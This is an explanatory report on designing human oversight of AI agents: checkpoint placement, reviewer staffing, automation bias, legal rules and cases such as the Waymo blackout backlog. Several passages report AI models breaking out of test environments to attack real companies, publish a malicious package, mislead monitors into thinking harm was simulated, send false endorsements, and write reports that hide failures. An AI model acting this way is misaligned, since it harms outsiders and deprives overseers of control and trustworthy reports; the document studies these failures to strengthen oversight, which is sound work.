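If a person had checked every message, upload and form before it went out, they would have caught many of the mistakes that AI agents made in 2025 and 2026. But checking everything would leave that person little time for other work, and the operator would lose most of the benefit of using an agent. So the operator has to decide which actions need a person's approval and which can rely on live monitoring, limits set in advance or a later audit.

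### Matching the oversight to the action

Researchers, AI companies and government institutes that met in Singapore in May 2026 set out the general principle that people should make decisions at defined points, chosen according to how risky, reversible and sensitive each action is. Singapore's framework for AI agents lists four triggers for approval: high-stakes decisions, irreversible actions, unusual behaviour, and boundaries that users have set.

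For untargeted actions, the effect on outsiders matters most. An agent that reorganises its operator's private files can do a lot of damage, but the harm falls on the operator, who can decide how much checking is worthwhile. When the harm falls on strangers, the operator has to consider whether it could undo the effects, how sure it is about who will be affected, and how soon the effects will occur.

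Speed determines whether live monitoring can work. It protects outsiders only if

time to notice + time to stop < time until the action affects somebody

A person who needs three minutes to notice and stop a mistake can prevent a wrong refund that the bank processes overnight, but not an email that arrives in two seconds. If the operator holds all outgoing mail for ten minutes, the person has time to stop the email too.

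| Action | Effect on outsiders | Can the operator undo it? | Suitable oversight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Editing a private draft | None | Yes | Limits and later audit |
| Downloading pages from a public archive | Small for each page, larger in total | No, but the load ends when the downloads stop | A limit on speed, and later audit |
| Changing delivery routes during the day | Late parcels | Mostly, within an hour | Live monitoring |
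| Writing to strangers, publishing software or filing an official form | Possibly serious | Rarely in full | Approval beforehand |
| Blocking a fast-moving computer attack | Possible loss of service, but delay may be worse | Usually | Narrow limits, an immediate alert and later audit |

In borderline cases, a rough calculation helps. Suppose that a proportion *p* of actions of some kind would cause harm *H*, and that a reviewer catches a proportion *q* of those. Each review then prevents harm worth *p* × *q* × *H* on average. If one message in 200 would cost somebody $500, and the reviewer catches half of the bad ones, a review prevents

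0.005 × 0.5 × $500 = $1.25

of harm. Three minutes of the reviewer's time, at $20 an hour, costs $1. If the operator could correct each mistake afterwards and leave only $50 of harm, the review would prevent about 13 cents' worth, and a later audit would make more sense. The operator pays for the review while strangers suffer the harm, so the operator has a motive to underestimate *H*, and breaking even is too low a standard.

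Spain's data protection authority has adopted a simpler test, which Nannini and colleagues describe. An agent should have human oversight if it processes untrusted input, accesses sensitive data, and also acts on its own in ways that affect people. The rule is useful for preventing data leaks, but it doesn't cover some untargeted actions. The agent that sent the false murder tip in Philadelphia apparently needed no sensitive data, so it could have acted alone under this rule.

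The principle from the Singapore meeting also allows operators to relax approval requirements as an agent proves reliable. This is sensible, but showing that an agent rarely fails takes a long record. By the rule of three, 300 actions without a failure rule out only failure rates above about 1%. An agent that takes 1,000 actions an hour with a failure rate just below that could still make nearly ten mistakes an hour. The record also has to come from similar actions, since thousands of well-edited private documents are little evidence of how an agent will write to strangers. Zhu and Cai (2026), in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, propose widening what an agent may do only where there is evidence that people can detect its failures and recover from them safely.

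### Placing the checkpoint just before the outside effect

A checkpoint usually belongs at the last moment before an action affects somebody else, such as just before the agent sends an email, submits a form or uploads a software package to a public library. A refusal at that point still prevents any harm to outsiders. An earlier checkpoint shows the reviewer only what the agent plans to do, and the agent may later do something different, as Anthropic's research model did when its practice machine disappeared.

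The agent can work alone until it reaches a step that needs human approval. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026) recommends using drafts, dry runs and staged execution wherever a task permits them, and having a person confirm the next step when it is irreversible, ambiguous or outside the agent's ordinary scope. It also recommends a preview of the whole plan, a way to pause the agent or take over, and an explanation of why the agent considers a step appropriate.

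The last moment when a person can prevent an outside effect isn't always obvious. Saving a calendar entry may send invitations to everyone on it. Adding code to a shared project may trigger a program that publishes a new version minutes later. To find that moment, the operator has to start from the outside effect and work back through the automatic steps to the last one a person can still prevent.

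An approval should cover only what the reviewer saw. If the agent then rewrites the message or adds ten recipients, it needs a new approval, and software separate from the agent should enforce this. Nannini and colleagues also recommend checking again after a long wait, because circumstances may have changed.

When an action is held for approval, Nannini and colleagues suggest tracing which of the agent's other planned actions depend on it and suspending only those. An agent waiting for permission to write to a supplier can still update its own records, but it should not book a delivery that depends on the supplier's answer. Letting unrelated work continue removes one of the main reasons operators have for abolishing checkpoints.

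The operator also has to decide what happens if nobody responds. An agent should not message a stranger unless someone approves. But *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) warns that a checkpoint with no exceptions can become unsafe when delay would do more harm than the action. It adds that if exceptions leave no lasting record, the checkpoint becomes optional whenever people are under pressure. The operator should therefore define emergency exceptions narrowly and make someone responsible for reviewing each use.

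### What the reviewer has to see

A box with the words "The agent wants to send an email. Allow?" gives the reviewer almost nothing to judge. The AI Village emails of autumn 2025 show what a better screen would contain. Before the agents promoted their benefits tool to more charities, a reviewer would have needed to see:

- *The proposed change.* This is the full text of the message, with its claim about Heifer International shown next to the charity's two refusals.
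- *Who it affects.* The screen should show how many charities would receive the message and where the agents got the addresses. It should also mention the poor families who might rely on the tool.
- *The authority for it.* The screen should show whether anyone had told the agents to write to charities, and whether Heifer had agreed to the use of its name.
- *What nobody can undo.* A charity that has read a false endorsement may already have acted on it or passed it on.

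Nannini and colleagues add the consequences of not acting, including any deadline. Without this information, a reviewer can't tell whether there is time to ask a question.

Permission and authority are easy to confuse. Nannini and colleagues use permission to mean that the software doesn't block an action, and authority to mean that the right person has made an informed decision about it. Zhu and Cai distinguish the person who delegates a task, the person who approves or monitors the work, and the people it affects, who may not have delegated anything. A manager can authorise an agent to use the company's email account, but cannot consent on behalf of the people who will receive the messages.

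Asking an agent to name the person who authorized its action can expose a problem, as it did when Anthropic questioned Claude Opus 4.7 about the real company the model had attacked. A required field for that person's name would raise the question before every such action.

Where possible, the facts on the screen should come from logs and software separate from the agent. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, cite evidence that agents can misrepresent the reasoning behind their actions and write reports that hide failures. A program can count the recipients, check whether each address appears on any page the agent has read, and show what has changed since the last approval. The agent can still give its reasons for acting, as long as the screen labels them as the agent's own account.

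The reviewer also has to understand the information and be able to act on it. *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026) studied a computational biology laboratory that uses AI agents. The Social Science Research Council's summary lists four components of effective oversight that emerged from the fieldwork: knowing what the system can and cannot do, seeing enough of what it does, having meaningful control over it, and stepping in before a small problem becomes a serious one. A reviewer who has full information but cannot refuse an action lacks the last two.

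### When there is no single decision to approve

Some harm builds up through many small actions, none of which looks worth stopping. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a research leader whose agent handles dozens of messages an hour, sorting them, writing routine replies, declining requests and arranging meetings. She might as well write the replies herself if she had to approve each one, but if she looked only at monthly totals, she would miss a reply that revealed a student's unpublished results.

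Baum and colleagues propose that the human do most of her overseeing before the agent starts. She writes what they call a *normative agenda*, which sets out rules, constraints, values and when the agent must hand a matter to her. It might tell the agent to keep unpublished work confidential and to refer every journalist to her. The agent then works within the agenda. Afterwards she inspects the logs and the agent's reasons, and revises the agenda.

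The idea draws on the engineer Thomas Sheridan's account of supervising automated machinery, in which a supervisor plans the task, teaches the machine, monitors it, intervenes and learns from the result. Monitoring is the hardest to sustain because attention drifts, and it becomes less practical as the machine does more by itself. Baum and colleagues therefore put more human effort into planning and teaching beforehand and learning afterwards.

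A rule such as "be polite" covers individual replies but not larger purposes. A self-driving car can brake and merge perfectly and still fail to put safety ahead of speed, as its passenger wants. Human assistants pick up such purposes through training and conversation. Baum and colleagues argue that we can't assume an agent will do the same, so its instructions have to state those purposes.

Things can still go wrong at four stages, which Baum and colleagues name. Roughly, the research leader may choose a bad rule (specification), the system may turn a good rule into the wrong constraint (translation), the agent may break that constraint (compliance), or the leader may fail to notice (inspection). They think she must answer for what the agent does even if she was not at fault, because she had the chance to take precautions.

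This proposal is weak for outsiders because the agenda expresses the research leader's commitments, and her correspondents have no part in writing it. Inspection also improves the rules only after somebody has received a bad reply. This is tolerable when the research leader can apologise and correct the reply, but much less so when the agent has published a patient's name. Baum and colleagues keep a role for approval, since the agenda specifies when the agent must stop and ask. Those conditions should include any irreversible effect on a stranger.

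Mitchell and colleagues argue that "oversight degrades the overseer", because people who use AI systems for long periods lose some of the skill and awareness needed to supervise them. A research leader who no longer reads her own correspondence may become worse at writing the agenda and at spotting a bad reply in the logs. Mitchell and colleagues want developers to add deliberate friction at important moments and to help people regain an understanding of what the agent is doing. They also want organisations that use agents to rotate reviewers and preserve their expertise.

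The two proposals are compatible. Both reject constant approval requests, and the research leader could set rules in advance while still answering a share of the messages herself. Experienced software developers already mix methods in this way. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar and Passi, 2026), based on interviews with 17 of them, found control in advance, joint planning with the agent, live monitoring and later review.

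### What the law requires

Article 14 of the EU AI Act is the main legal rule on human oversight of civilian AI systems. It requires providers to design high-risk systems so that they can be "effectively overseen by natural persons" while in use. The people who oversee a system must be able, "as appropriate and proportionate", to:

- understand what it can and cannot do, and monitor it for anomalies;
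- remain aware of the tendency to rely too much on its output;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- intervene, or interrupt it with a "stop" button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state.

For systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical traits, the article also requires two competent people to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it. Some policing, migration and border uses are exempt.

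Article 14 does not apply yet because the amendment that postponed Article 27 also postponed Article 14. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the new dates are 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems in fields such as employment and education, and 2 August 2028 for AI built into products covered by safety legislation.

The text doesn't require approval before every action. Nannini and colleagues read it as letting the provider choose, based on its risk assessment, whether oversight happens before, during or after an action. They argue that later review alone is insufficient for irreversible acts, such as sending emails to third parties or making payments, if it would leave an unacceptable risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. In those cases, they say, a person must be able to intervene in real time, for example through a confirmation prompt.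 A company could therefore acknowledge that its emails are irreversible and still conclude that the remaining risk is acceptable.

Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026), in *Regulating AI Agents*, doubt that Article 14 of the EU AI Act will work well for agents. Providers must build or specify oversight measures, but in their reading the Act does not clearly oblige the organisation using the system to implement all of them. An emergency stop also depends on someone having anticipated what should trigger it, and reversal requires a safe earlier state to return to. Because these objections concern the later stages of oversight, they strengthen the case for requiring approval before the agent acts.

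US Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, the main American rule for autonomous weapons, is similarly flexible. Its January 2023 version requires that these weapons allow commanders and operators "to exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use ...", but it does not require a person to approve each strike. American officials have explained that the appropriate level varies with the weapon and the situation, and that judgement need not mean manual control.

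The directive makes the standard more concrete by requiring a weapon to complete its attacks within a period and area consistent with the commander's intentions, or else stop or request further instructions. It also requires senior officials to review most new autonomous weapons before development and again before use, though they can waive the reviews in cases of urgent military need. A law passed in 2023 requires the department to notify Congress within 30 days of changing the directive.

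The directive in effect permits anticipatory oversight, because people can exercise much of their judgement before launch. This flexibility is reasonable for a ship's defences against incoming missiles, which leave no time for a person to approve each response. But the word "appropriate" sets no minimum, so outsiders cannot easily tell when a commander has exercised too little judgement. A civilian operator who adopts the same word should record what it means for each kind of action.

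### Experiments comparing oversight designs

Few experiments have compared these designs directly. *Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested four strategies with 48 participants, using agents that operated live websites. The strategies differed in how the person and the agent divided the work and in how closely the person was involved. Agents took problematic actions less often under plan-based strategies, but these strategies did not bring equally strong gains in people's ability to stop a problematic action once it became visible.

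This result supports reviewing a plan early, but not as a substitute for a later checkpoint. A plan can rule out contacting strangers altogether, and the final check catches a message that departs from the plan. Chen and colleagues also found that participants' decisions to intervene depended partly on whether a risky moment seemed to call for judgement. No strategy was best on every measure of participants' opinions, and the clearest context-dependent differences were in how much participants trusted the agent.

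In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) tested how much the visibility of a failure matters. They had 36 people complete Python programming tasks with an agent. Each participant saw correct code, code with a hidden defect that passed the available checks, and code that visibly failed. The team recorded where participants looked, what they clicked and how their bodies responded. Participants readily identified the visible failures but often missed the hidden defects, even when highly confident. Some ran only general checks, some never produced evidence that would have exposed the defect, and others saw such evidence and misread it.

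The experiment measured whether code was correct, which is easier to judge than whether a stranger would object to a message. Even so, it suggests that an approval screen should make hidden problems visible. A reviewer is more likely to miss the problem in a list of 200 plausible email addresses than to miss a warning that the agent has never seen 180 of them on any page.

Showing people everything is a poor alternative. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) found in three user studies that basic records of an agent's steps were cumbersome to check. A new interface reduced the time participants spent finding errors. This helps when actions are waiting for review, but it doesn't necessarily mean that people catch more errors.

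There is also limited evidence for reviewing fewer actions more carefully. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* cites a 2025 comparison in which sending only selected cases to people detected about 15% more covert misbehaviour than reviewing everything, at a false-alarm rate of 1%. This suggests that selective review can do better, but one comparison at one setting can't establish how often it will.

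### How many reviewers it takes

The number of reviewers an operator needs depends on how many actions its agents take, what share the system holds for approval, and how long each review lasts:

reviewers fully occupied = actions per hour × share held × minutes per review ÷ 60

Suppose agents take 1,000 actions an hour and each review takes three minutes. If the system holds 2% of actions for review, there are 20 reviews an hour, which take 60 minutes and fully occupy one person. If it holds 5%, there are 50 reviews, which take 150 minutes and require two and a half people. Reviewing every action would require 50 people.

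A fully occupied reviewer cannot keep up in practice, because held actions arrive unevenly. If they arrive at random and review times vary around an average of three minutes, standard queueing formulas give these waits:

| Share held | Reviews per hour | Reviewers | How busy they are | Average wait before review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10 | 1 | 50% | 3 minutes |
| 1.6% | 16 | 1 | 80% | 12 minutes |
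| 1.9% | 19 | 1 | 95% | 57 minutes |
| 2% | 20 | 1 | 100% | Keeps growing |
| 2% | 20 | 2 | 50% | 1 minute |
| 5% | 50 | 3 | 83% | 4 minutes |

Raising the share of actions held for review from 1.6% to 1.9% adds three reviews an hour but makes the average wait nearly five times as long. An operator with one reviewer should therefore hold no more than about 1.6% of actions, and fewer if the reviewer needs breaks. Agents also work at night, so reviewers are needed for all 168 hours of the week. Staffing one reviewer's seat takes about five employees working 35 hours each, and the three seats needed to review 5% of actions take 14 or 15.

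If too many actions need approval, the obvious response is to raise the threshold for holding one until the queue fits the staff. This protects the schedule and leaves outsiders exposed, because the actions were risky enough to hold before the queue became too long. Slowing the agents down is safer. If 5% of actions really do need approval, one reviewer working at 80% of capacity can support

16 ÷ 0.05 = 320 actions an hour

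The operator then has to hire more reviewers or accept the slower pace. The same calculation applies whenever it adds agents. According to *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), agents' output can exceed what their reviewers can properly examine long before a failure reveals the problem.

With a single reviewer, keeping the 5% threshold may stop fewer harmful actions than holding a smaller share for review, because 50 reviews an hour leave only 72 seconds for each. Suppose the riskiest 2% of actions include 60% of the harmful ones, and a reviewer with three minutes for each action catches 80% of those. The checkpoint then stops 48% of all harmful actions. If the riskiest 5% include 85% of the harmful actions but a hurried reviewer catches only 40% of those, the checkpoint stops 34%.

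*Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) uses 125 actions by coding agents to simulate how a reviewer becomes less reliable as reviews accumulate. The simulated reviewer was perfectly reliable for a fixed number of reviews, then lost two percentage points of reliability with each further one, down to a minimum of 20%. When reliability began to fall after 25 reviews, the best policy held 64% of actions for review and let 42% of the dangerous ones through, compared with 57% when every action was held. When it began to fall after 50 reviews, the best policy held 72% and let 22% of the dangerous ones through, compared with 39% when every action was held.

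Turan assumed that reviewers tire in this way, so the simulation cannot show that they do. About two thirds of the actions were dangerous enough to need approval or refusal, far more than in ordinary work, so an operator should not copy the 64%. But in ordinary work too, holding more actions for review may eventually let more harm through.

The threshold also depends on whose judgement it reflects. Turan had an AI model label the same 125 actions while playing three kinds of reviewer. The pragmatic one considered 87 of them safe, and the cautious one only 45. Human reviewers might differ by more or less than this. A staffing calculation can't determine how much risk to strangers is acceptable, so the operator has to decide that before working out how many reviewers it needs.

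*Batch approval* can reduce a reviewer's work by letting them approve a group of similar actions together. If the 50 held actions are five sets of ten messages, each based on one text, and a set takes six minutes to review, the reviewer needs 30 minutes instead of 150. This works when the items in each set share the features that matter, such as the wording, the kind of recipient and the authority for sending them.

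It works poorly when the danger lies in a few unusual items. Suppose that a batch contains 200 messages, four of which would harm somebody, and the reviewer reads ten at random. The chance of missing all four is

(196/200) × (195/199) × … × (187/191) ≈ 0.81

so the reviewer would approve the batch without seeing a harmful message about four times out of five. Software should pick out the items that differ from the rest, such as a recipient in another country or a message that names a third party, and send them for individual review. Each batch also needs a maximum size, because a single click can now affect 200 people. For actions that nobody can undo, the operator should keep batches small enough for the reviewer to read every item.

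## How human review fails, and how the failure shows

Harmful actions can get through a well-placed, properly staffed checkpoint if nobody really reviews them. In 2024, Sarah Sterz and colleagues set out four things a person needs to oversee a system effectively: the power to change what it does, access to the relevant facts, enough self-control to act on their own judgement, and intentions that fit the role. A reviewer can lack any of these even when the records show an approval for every action.

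Many policies assume that reviewers can do the job. In 2022, the researcher Ben Green examined 41 policies that require human oversight of government algorithms. He concluded that people are mostly unable to do what these policies ask, and that the policies make flawed systems look acceptable without fixing them. He wanted agencies to produce evidence that oversight works before relying on it, and to submit that evidence for public approval. Green focused mainly on tools that advise officials, such as risk scores for defendants. AI agents ask for decisions far more often, and some data on how people respond is now available.

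### Approving by habit

Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, can ask its user for permission before it runs a command. Users approve 97% of these requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most commands are harmless, so a careful reviewer would approve most of them too. But users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents, which suggests they object when they have something substantial to read.

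To measure how often people catch dangerous commands, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for what they knew only as a coding study. Partway through each session, one permission request displayed a clearly dangerous command, but the displayed text was fake, so approving it did no damage. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more other requests.

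The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than ordinary users. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, because it was about to replace most of these requests with an automatic check. That check blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%.

Anthropic's figures suggest that a person adds little as a second layer behind the automatic check. The testers caught six of the 116 commands that the check missed, or about 5%, and 137 of the 937 that it blocked, or about 15%. They therefore did worse on the commands where they would have been most useful, and adding them would have raised the total caught only from 89.0% to 89.6%. People might look harder if they saw only the few doubtful cases that a check referred to them, but this experiment did not test that.

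Users also find ways to avoid permission requests. By June 2026, about half of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written rules that let some commands run without a request, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off.

Users who skip approval requests may still be supervising the agent. The Decoder reports that in a study Anthropic published in February 2026, new users let the agent run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, and the most experienced users did so in more than 40%. But the experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for beginners. They seem to have moved from approving each step to watching and stepping in. That may work well when the agent is editing a programmer's own files, but not when it is emailing strangers.

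One sign of habitual approval is that reviewers catch a smaller share of bad requests as requests accumulate. Another is a growing number of rules that let actions proceed without a request.

### Deferring to the machine

A reviewer can also examine a case properly and still let the machine's answer replace their own. Psychologists call this *automation bias*. The EDPS describes a 2023 experiment in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms, each with a rating that supposedly came from an AI system. When the suggested rating was wrong, the radiologists' accuracy fell sharply at every level of experience. The most experienced group rated about 82% of the images correctly when the suggestion was right, and about 46% when it was wrong.

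From 2017, police in Durham, England, used a program that rated suspects' risk of reoffending as low, moderate or high. Officers made the final decision, but they often followed the rating.

Deference can be sensible for the reviewer personally, because someone who wrongly overrules the system may have to explain why, while nobody is likely to blame them for agreeing with it. Reviewers may also lose the skill they need to disagree, a concern that Mitchell and colleagues trace to a 1983 paper by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge.

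An operator can detect deference by asking reviewers to judge some cases before they see the system's recommendation. If reviewers are right 80% of the time on their own but only 45% of the time after seeing a wrong recommendation, they are often following the system instead of their own judgment. A high rate of agreement is not enough to show deference, since a good reviewer should usually agree with a good system.

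### Seeing only the system's own account

Some reviewers pay attention and think for themselves, but have only the information the system provides. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which experienced programmers treated an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do.

Anthropic made a similar mistake in July 2026, when it relied largely on what its models had written to explain why they attacked real companies. In September, it said it should not have made such strong claims about the models' beliefs on that basis. Asking a model directly was not much more reliable, because Claude Mythos 5 was more willing to admit that its actions might have done harm when investigators told it no outside observer would see its answers.

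Automated reviewers can be misled by the same account. Anthropic tested whether its newer monitors would have caught the incidents. Monitors that read a model's reasoning after a run would have missed the Mythos 5 case, because the reasoning misled them into judging that the environment was simulated and nobody was being harmed, but they caught the other incidents. Separate monitors that can block an action while the model is running reliably caught this kind of behaviour.

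An operator can check whether an agent's summaries omit important information by giving the same actions to two reviewers. One sees only the summary, and the other sees the message itself, the list of recipients and the logs. If the second reviewer refuses many actions that the first approves, the summaries are missing information that reviewers need.

### Arriving after the effect

Nobody at Anthropic noticed the incidents in its security tests while they were happening. On 21 July 2026, a competitor, OpenAI, disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. This prompted Anthropic to start searching its own records on 23 July, and it stopped all its security tests the same day. It found three incidents on 24 July and notified the organisations on 27 July. At first it could reach only two of the three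 organisations, and neither had noticed anything.

The earliest of those three incidents happened in April, about three months earlier. Each run took 10 to 34 hours of active work, so reviewers would have had time to intervene. Anthropic acknowledged that watching the logs live, checking every route to the internet beforehand, or reading the transcripts more thoroughly could have revealed the problem sooner.

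The July search missed the fourth incident, which occurred in January, because it relied on an AI agent that overlooked a set of transcripts. Staff discovered the omission in August while gathering material for METR, the outside evaluator. Reading the selected transcripts more carefully would not have helped, because the incident was in the ones the agent overlooked.

Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts in two stages. The first flagged 9.2 million transcripts, or about 2%, that showed signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and Claude reviewed those in the second. A person who spent one minute on each would have needed about 153,000 hours, or roughly 85 working years. A search this large has to rely on machines, which in this case included a model from the same family as the ones under investigation.

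The wider search found all four known incidents again. This is a useful check, but four is a small number. If a search catches a share *s* of incidents, its chance of catching four independent ones is *s*⁴, which is 5% when *s* is about 0.47. Finding all four therefore rules out only catch rates below about 47%, with 95% confidence. The incidents were also not really independent, and Anthropic knew about them before the wider search, which may have influenced what it looked for.

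The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts* points out that a company's legal duty to report an incident begins when it knows about the incident, and that finding out is expensive. A company that never searches may therefore have nothing to report, so a lack of reports is weak evidence that no incidents occurred unless the company also says how it searched.

The most direct measure of lateness is the time between an action affecting somebody and a responsible person learning of it. For the January incident, this was about seven months. By contrast, PyPI's security systems removed Mythos 5's malicious package after about an hour, although Anthropic learned of it only in July.

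### Too many cases at once

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut off power to nearly a third of San Francisco and knocked out many traffic lights. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis there, had designed its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop. Sometimes a car also sent a request to a remote human assistant to confirm that it was safe to go, and waited for an answer. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but that a spike in requests created a backlog. Some cars waited at intersections and added to the congestion.

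Waymo gave California's transport regulator more detail on 30 January. Two weeks later, San Francisco's transport agency replied on behalf of the city's police, fire and emergency departments. The main accounts are Waymo (2026) and SFMTA's *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026).

| | Waymo's account | The city's account |
|---|---|---|
| When the trouble began | No notable problems at dark signals in the first hours; requests far above normal from about 5 p.m. | At about 2:20 p.m., a Waymo car blocked traffic where firefighters were arriving at the substation |
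| How large it was | 829 cars made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more, not all of them at dark signals | 42 reported incidents with a known location, compared with six the Saturday before |
| When it eased | Waymo suspended the service at about 5:55 p.m. | Most reports came between 6 and 8 p.m. |
| Emergency crews moving cars | Two known cases | At least four cases |
| Effect on emergency services | Waymo would not speculate | A stopped car delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes, and others got in the way at two fires |

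Waymo and the city agree that cars stopped and that people waited too long for an answer from Waymo. Their accounts differ partly because they recorded different things. Waymo logged every long stop, including ordinary ones in heavy traffic, but didn't publish how long the stops lasted or where they happened. The city recorded only what somebody reported, and it says its busy staff left many incidents out. Neither set of figures shows how many stops were due to the backlog.

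SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, and KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) both wrongly refer to more than 1,500 stalled taxis. Only 829 Waymo cars were in the area at any point that afternoon and evening, so both appear to have mistaken the number of stops for the number of cars.

Philip Koopman, a specialist in self-driving safety, called the episode an "operational management failure" and did not think the cars' software was at fault (Fortune, 2025). Waymo says it introduced the confirmation requests as a precaution during early deployment and has since been revising them to suit the size of its fleet.

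Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that about 70 assistants were on duty for 3,000 cars as of February 2026. If each car needed help 1% of the time, about 30 would need it at any moment, and 70 assistants would be plenty. That calculation works when cars need help for unrelated reasons, but if all 829 cars in the blackout had requested help at once, each assistant would have had about 12 cars to handle.

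A backlog can also outlast the surge that caused it. Suppose a team can answer 60 requests an hour and usually receives 40. A power cut raises this to 180 for one hour, leaving a backlog of 120, so the last car in the queue waits two hours. When requests return to normal, the team has capacity to clear only 20 of the backlog an hour:

120 ÷ (60 − 40) = 6 hours

These figures are invented, but a lingering backlog would help explain why reports in San Francisco peaked after Waymo had suspended the service. Stanford CIS, a technology law centre, noted that some taxis were blocking others. This probably made the backlog worse, because staff might have had to free the cars in a particular order.

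Waiting for a person caused the harm here, although it is usually the cautious choice. A car that stops for confirmation protects people crossing the road but holds up the ambulance behind it. Operators deciding what a system should do while it waits for approval therefore have to consider what happens if hundreds of systems wait at the same time.

There had been a warning on 8 June 2025, when the city's dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for emergency crews five times during an emergency and spent 38 minutes on the line without an effective response. Waymo acted only after the mayor sent a text message.

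Since the blackout, Waymo has added an alert for sudden rises in requests about dark signals, and can now mark an area as having no power so that its cars send fewer requests. These changes make sense, but they only address power cuts. In November 2026, Waymo paused its San Francisco service again after several cars got stuck on flooded streets and caused traffic jams (Campbell, 2026, *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*). A more general warning sign is a queue that grows faster than staff can clear it, which an operator can test for by simulating a surge.

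### Never hearing from the people affected

Reviewers learn little from their mistakes if the people affected never contact them. The organisations that Anthropic's models attacked had not noticed the attacks, so they could not complain. Others notice the harm but don't know who caused it, or decide that reporting it isn't worth the trouble.

In San Francisco, emergency dispatchers knew whom to contact but struggled to get through. Between about 3 and 8 p.m., they made 31 calls to Waymo's hotline and spent a total of 2 hours and 36 minutes on them, mostly on hold. One call lasted 53 minutes. According to SFCTA, Waymo told a city hearing in March that the surge in requests had delayed both hotline answers and help for the cars. The event that overloaded the reviewers also made it hard for dispatchers to tell them where the worst obstructions were.

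Residents had less direct access. The city counted 42 incidents, 32 of them from calls to 311, its general enquiries number. An operator that counted only the complaints it received might never have learned of those 32.

An operator can look for this failure by comparing the complaints it receives with problems recorded elsewhere, such as in calls to a city, posts on social media or reports to a software library. If others have recorded many more problems, complaints from the people affected aren't reaching the operator. The operator can also have a staff member pose as a member of the public, report a made-up problem, and time how long the report takes to reach someone who can stop the system.

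### Four tests of the reviewers

*Planted harmful cases* are the most direct measure of what reviewers catch. The operator mixes fake but realistic harmful requests into the queue, makes sure that approving one has no effect, and counts how many the reviewers refuse. Airports have long done something similar by adding images of weapons to X-ray scans of luggage.

A test with few planted cases can't rule out a substantial miss rate. By the rule of three, a reviewer who catches all 20 planted cases could still be missing up to about 15% of such cases. The test can also overstate reviewers' accuracy, because planted cases tend to be more obvious than real ones and colleagues warn each other about them.

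Planting too many cases also distorts the result. In a 2005 experiment by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, volunteers searching cluttered images missed about 7% of targets when half the images contained one, and about 30% when only one in 100 did. A reviewer who finds a planted case every few minutes may therefore do much better than one who faces a real case once a month.

*Rejection rates* are easy to collect, but the same rate can come from very different reviewers. Suppose that a share *p* of actions is harmful, and that a reviewer refuses a share *q* of the harmful ones and a share *f* of the harmless ones. Then

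rejection rate = *p* × *q* + (1 − *p*) × *f*

If 1% of actions are harmful, one reviewer might refuse all of those and 2% of the harmless ones. Another might refuse 13.6% of the harmful ones, like Anthropic's testers, and 2.9% of the harmless ones:

First reviewer: 0.01 × 1 + 0.99 × 0.02 ≈ 3.0%

Second reviewer: 0.01 × 0.136 + 0.99 × 0.029 ≈ 3.0%

Two reviewers can both reject 3% of an agent's actions, which is also the rate among users of Claude Code, even if one catches every harmful action and the other misses most of them. A high rate can also mislead, because users who reject 39% of an agent's plans may often be objecting to its programming style, which does not protect outsiders. Watching how the rate changes is more useful. If agents begin writing to strangers and the rejection rate stays the same, the operator should find out why.

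*Time per decision* can show that a reviewer did not read a message. At 240 words a minute, a 300-word message takes 75 seconds to read, so a reviewer who approves it in four seconds has not read it. A long time is much weaker evidence that the reviewer did read it, because they may have left the message open while doing something else. An average can hide very quick approvals. Nine approvals of five seconds and one of about 29 minutes average three minutes each, which looks like careful work, so the operator should look at the shortest decisions. Setting a minimum time will probably make reviewers wait before clicking without making them read.

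*Complaints per thousand actions* are the only one of these measures that comes from the people affected. They are also the most likely to be too low. Suppose that one action in 1,000 harms somebody, and that 2% of the people harmed complain to the operator. After 10,000 actions, about ten people have suffered harm. The chance that none of them has complained is

0.98¹⁰ ≈ 0.82

so the operator would probably have a perfect record. The rate can also rise for a good reason, such as a clearer contact address. In San Francisco, the city's 42 reports amount to about 26 for every 1,000 long stops that Waymo logged, but many of those stops obstructed nobody, and many that did obstruct somebody went unreported. To get a better estimate, the operator can ask a small random sample of recipients whether the action caused them any trouble, though this puts a further burden on people who never asked to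 be involved.

If reviewers do badly on these tests, telling them to concentrate is unlikely to help for long. The operator can give each reviewer fewer cases, provide better information, or slow the agents down, and then repeat the tests. The EDPS suggests that where people rely heavily on a system's recommendations, the organisation using it should treat the system as if it acted on its own. By the same reasoning, until reviewers can catch a reasonable share of planted cases, the operator should assume that nobody is checking the agents' actions and allow only those it would permit without human approval.

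## Notice, objection and repair for the people affected

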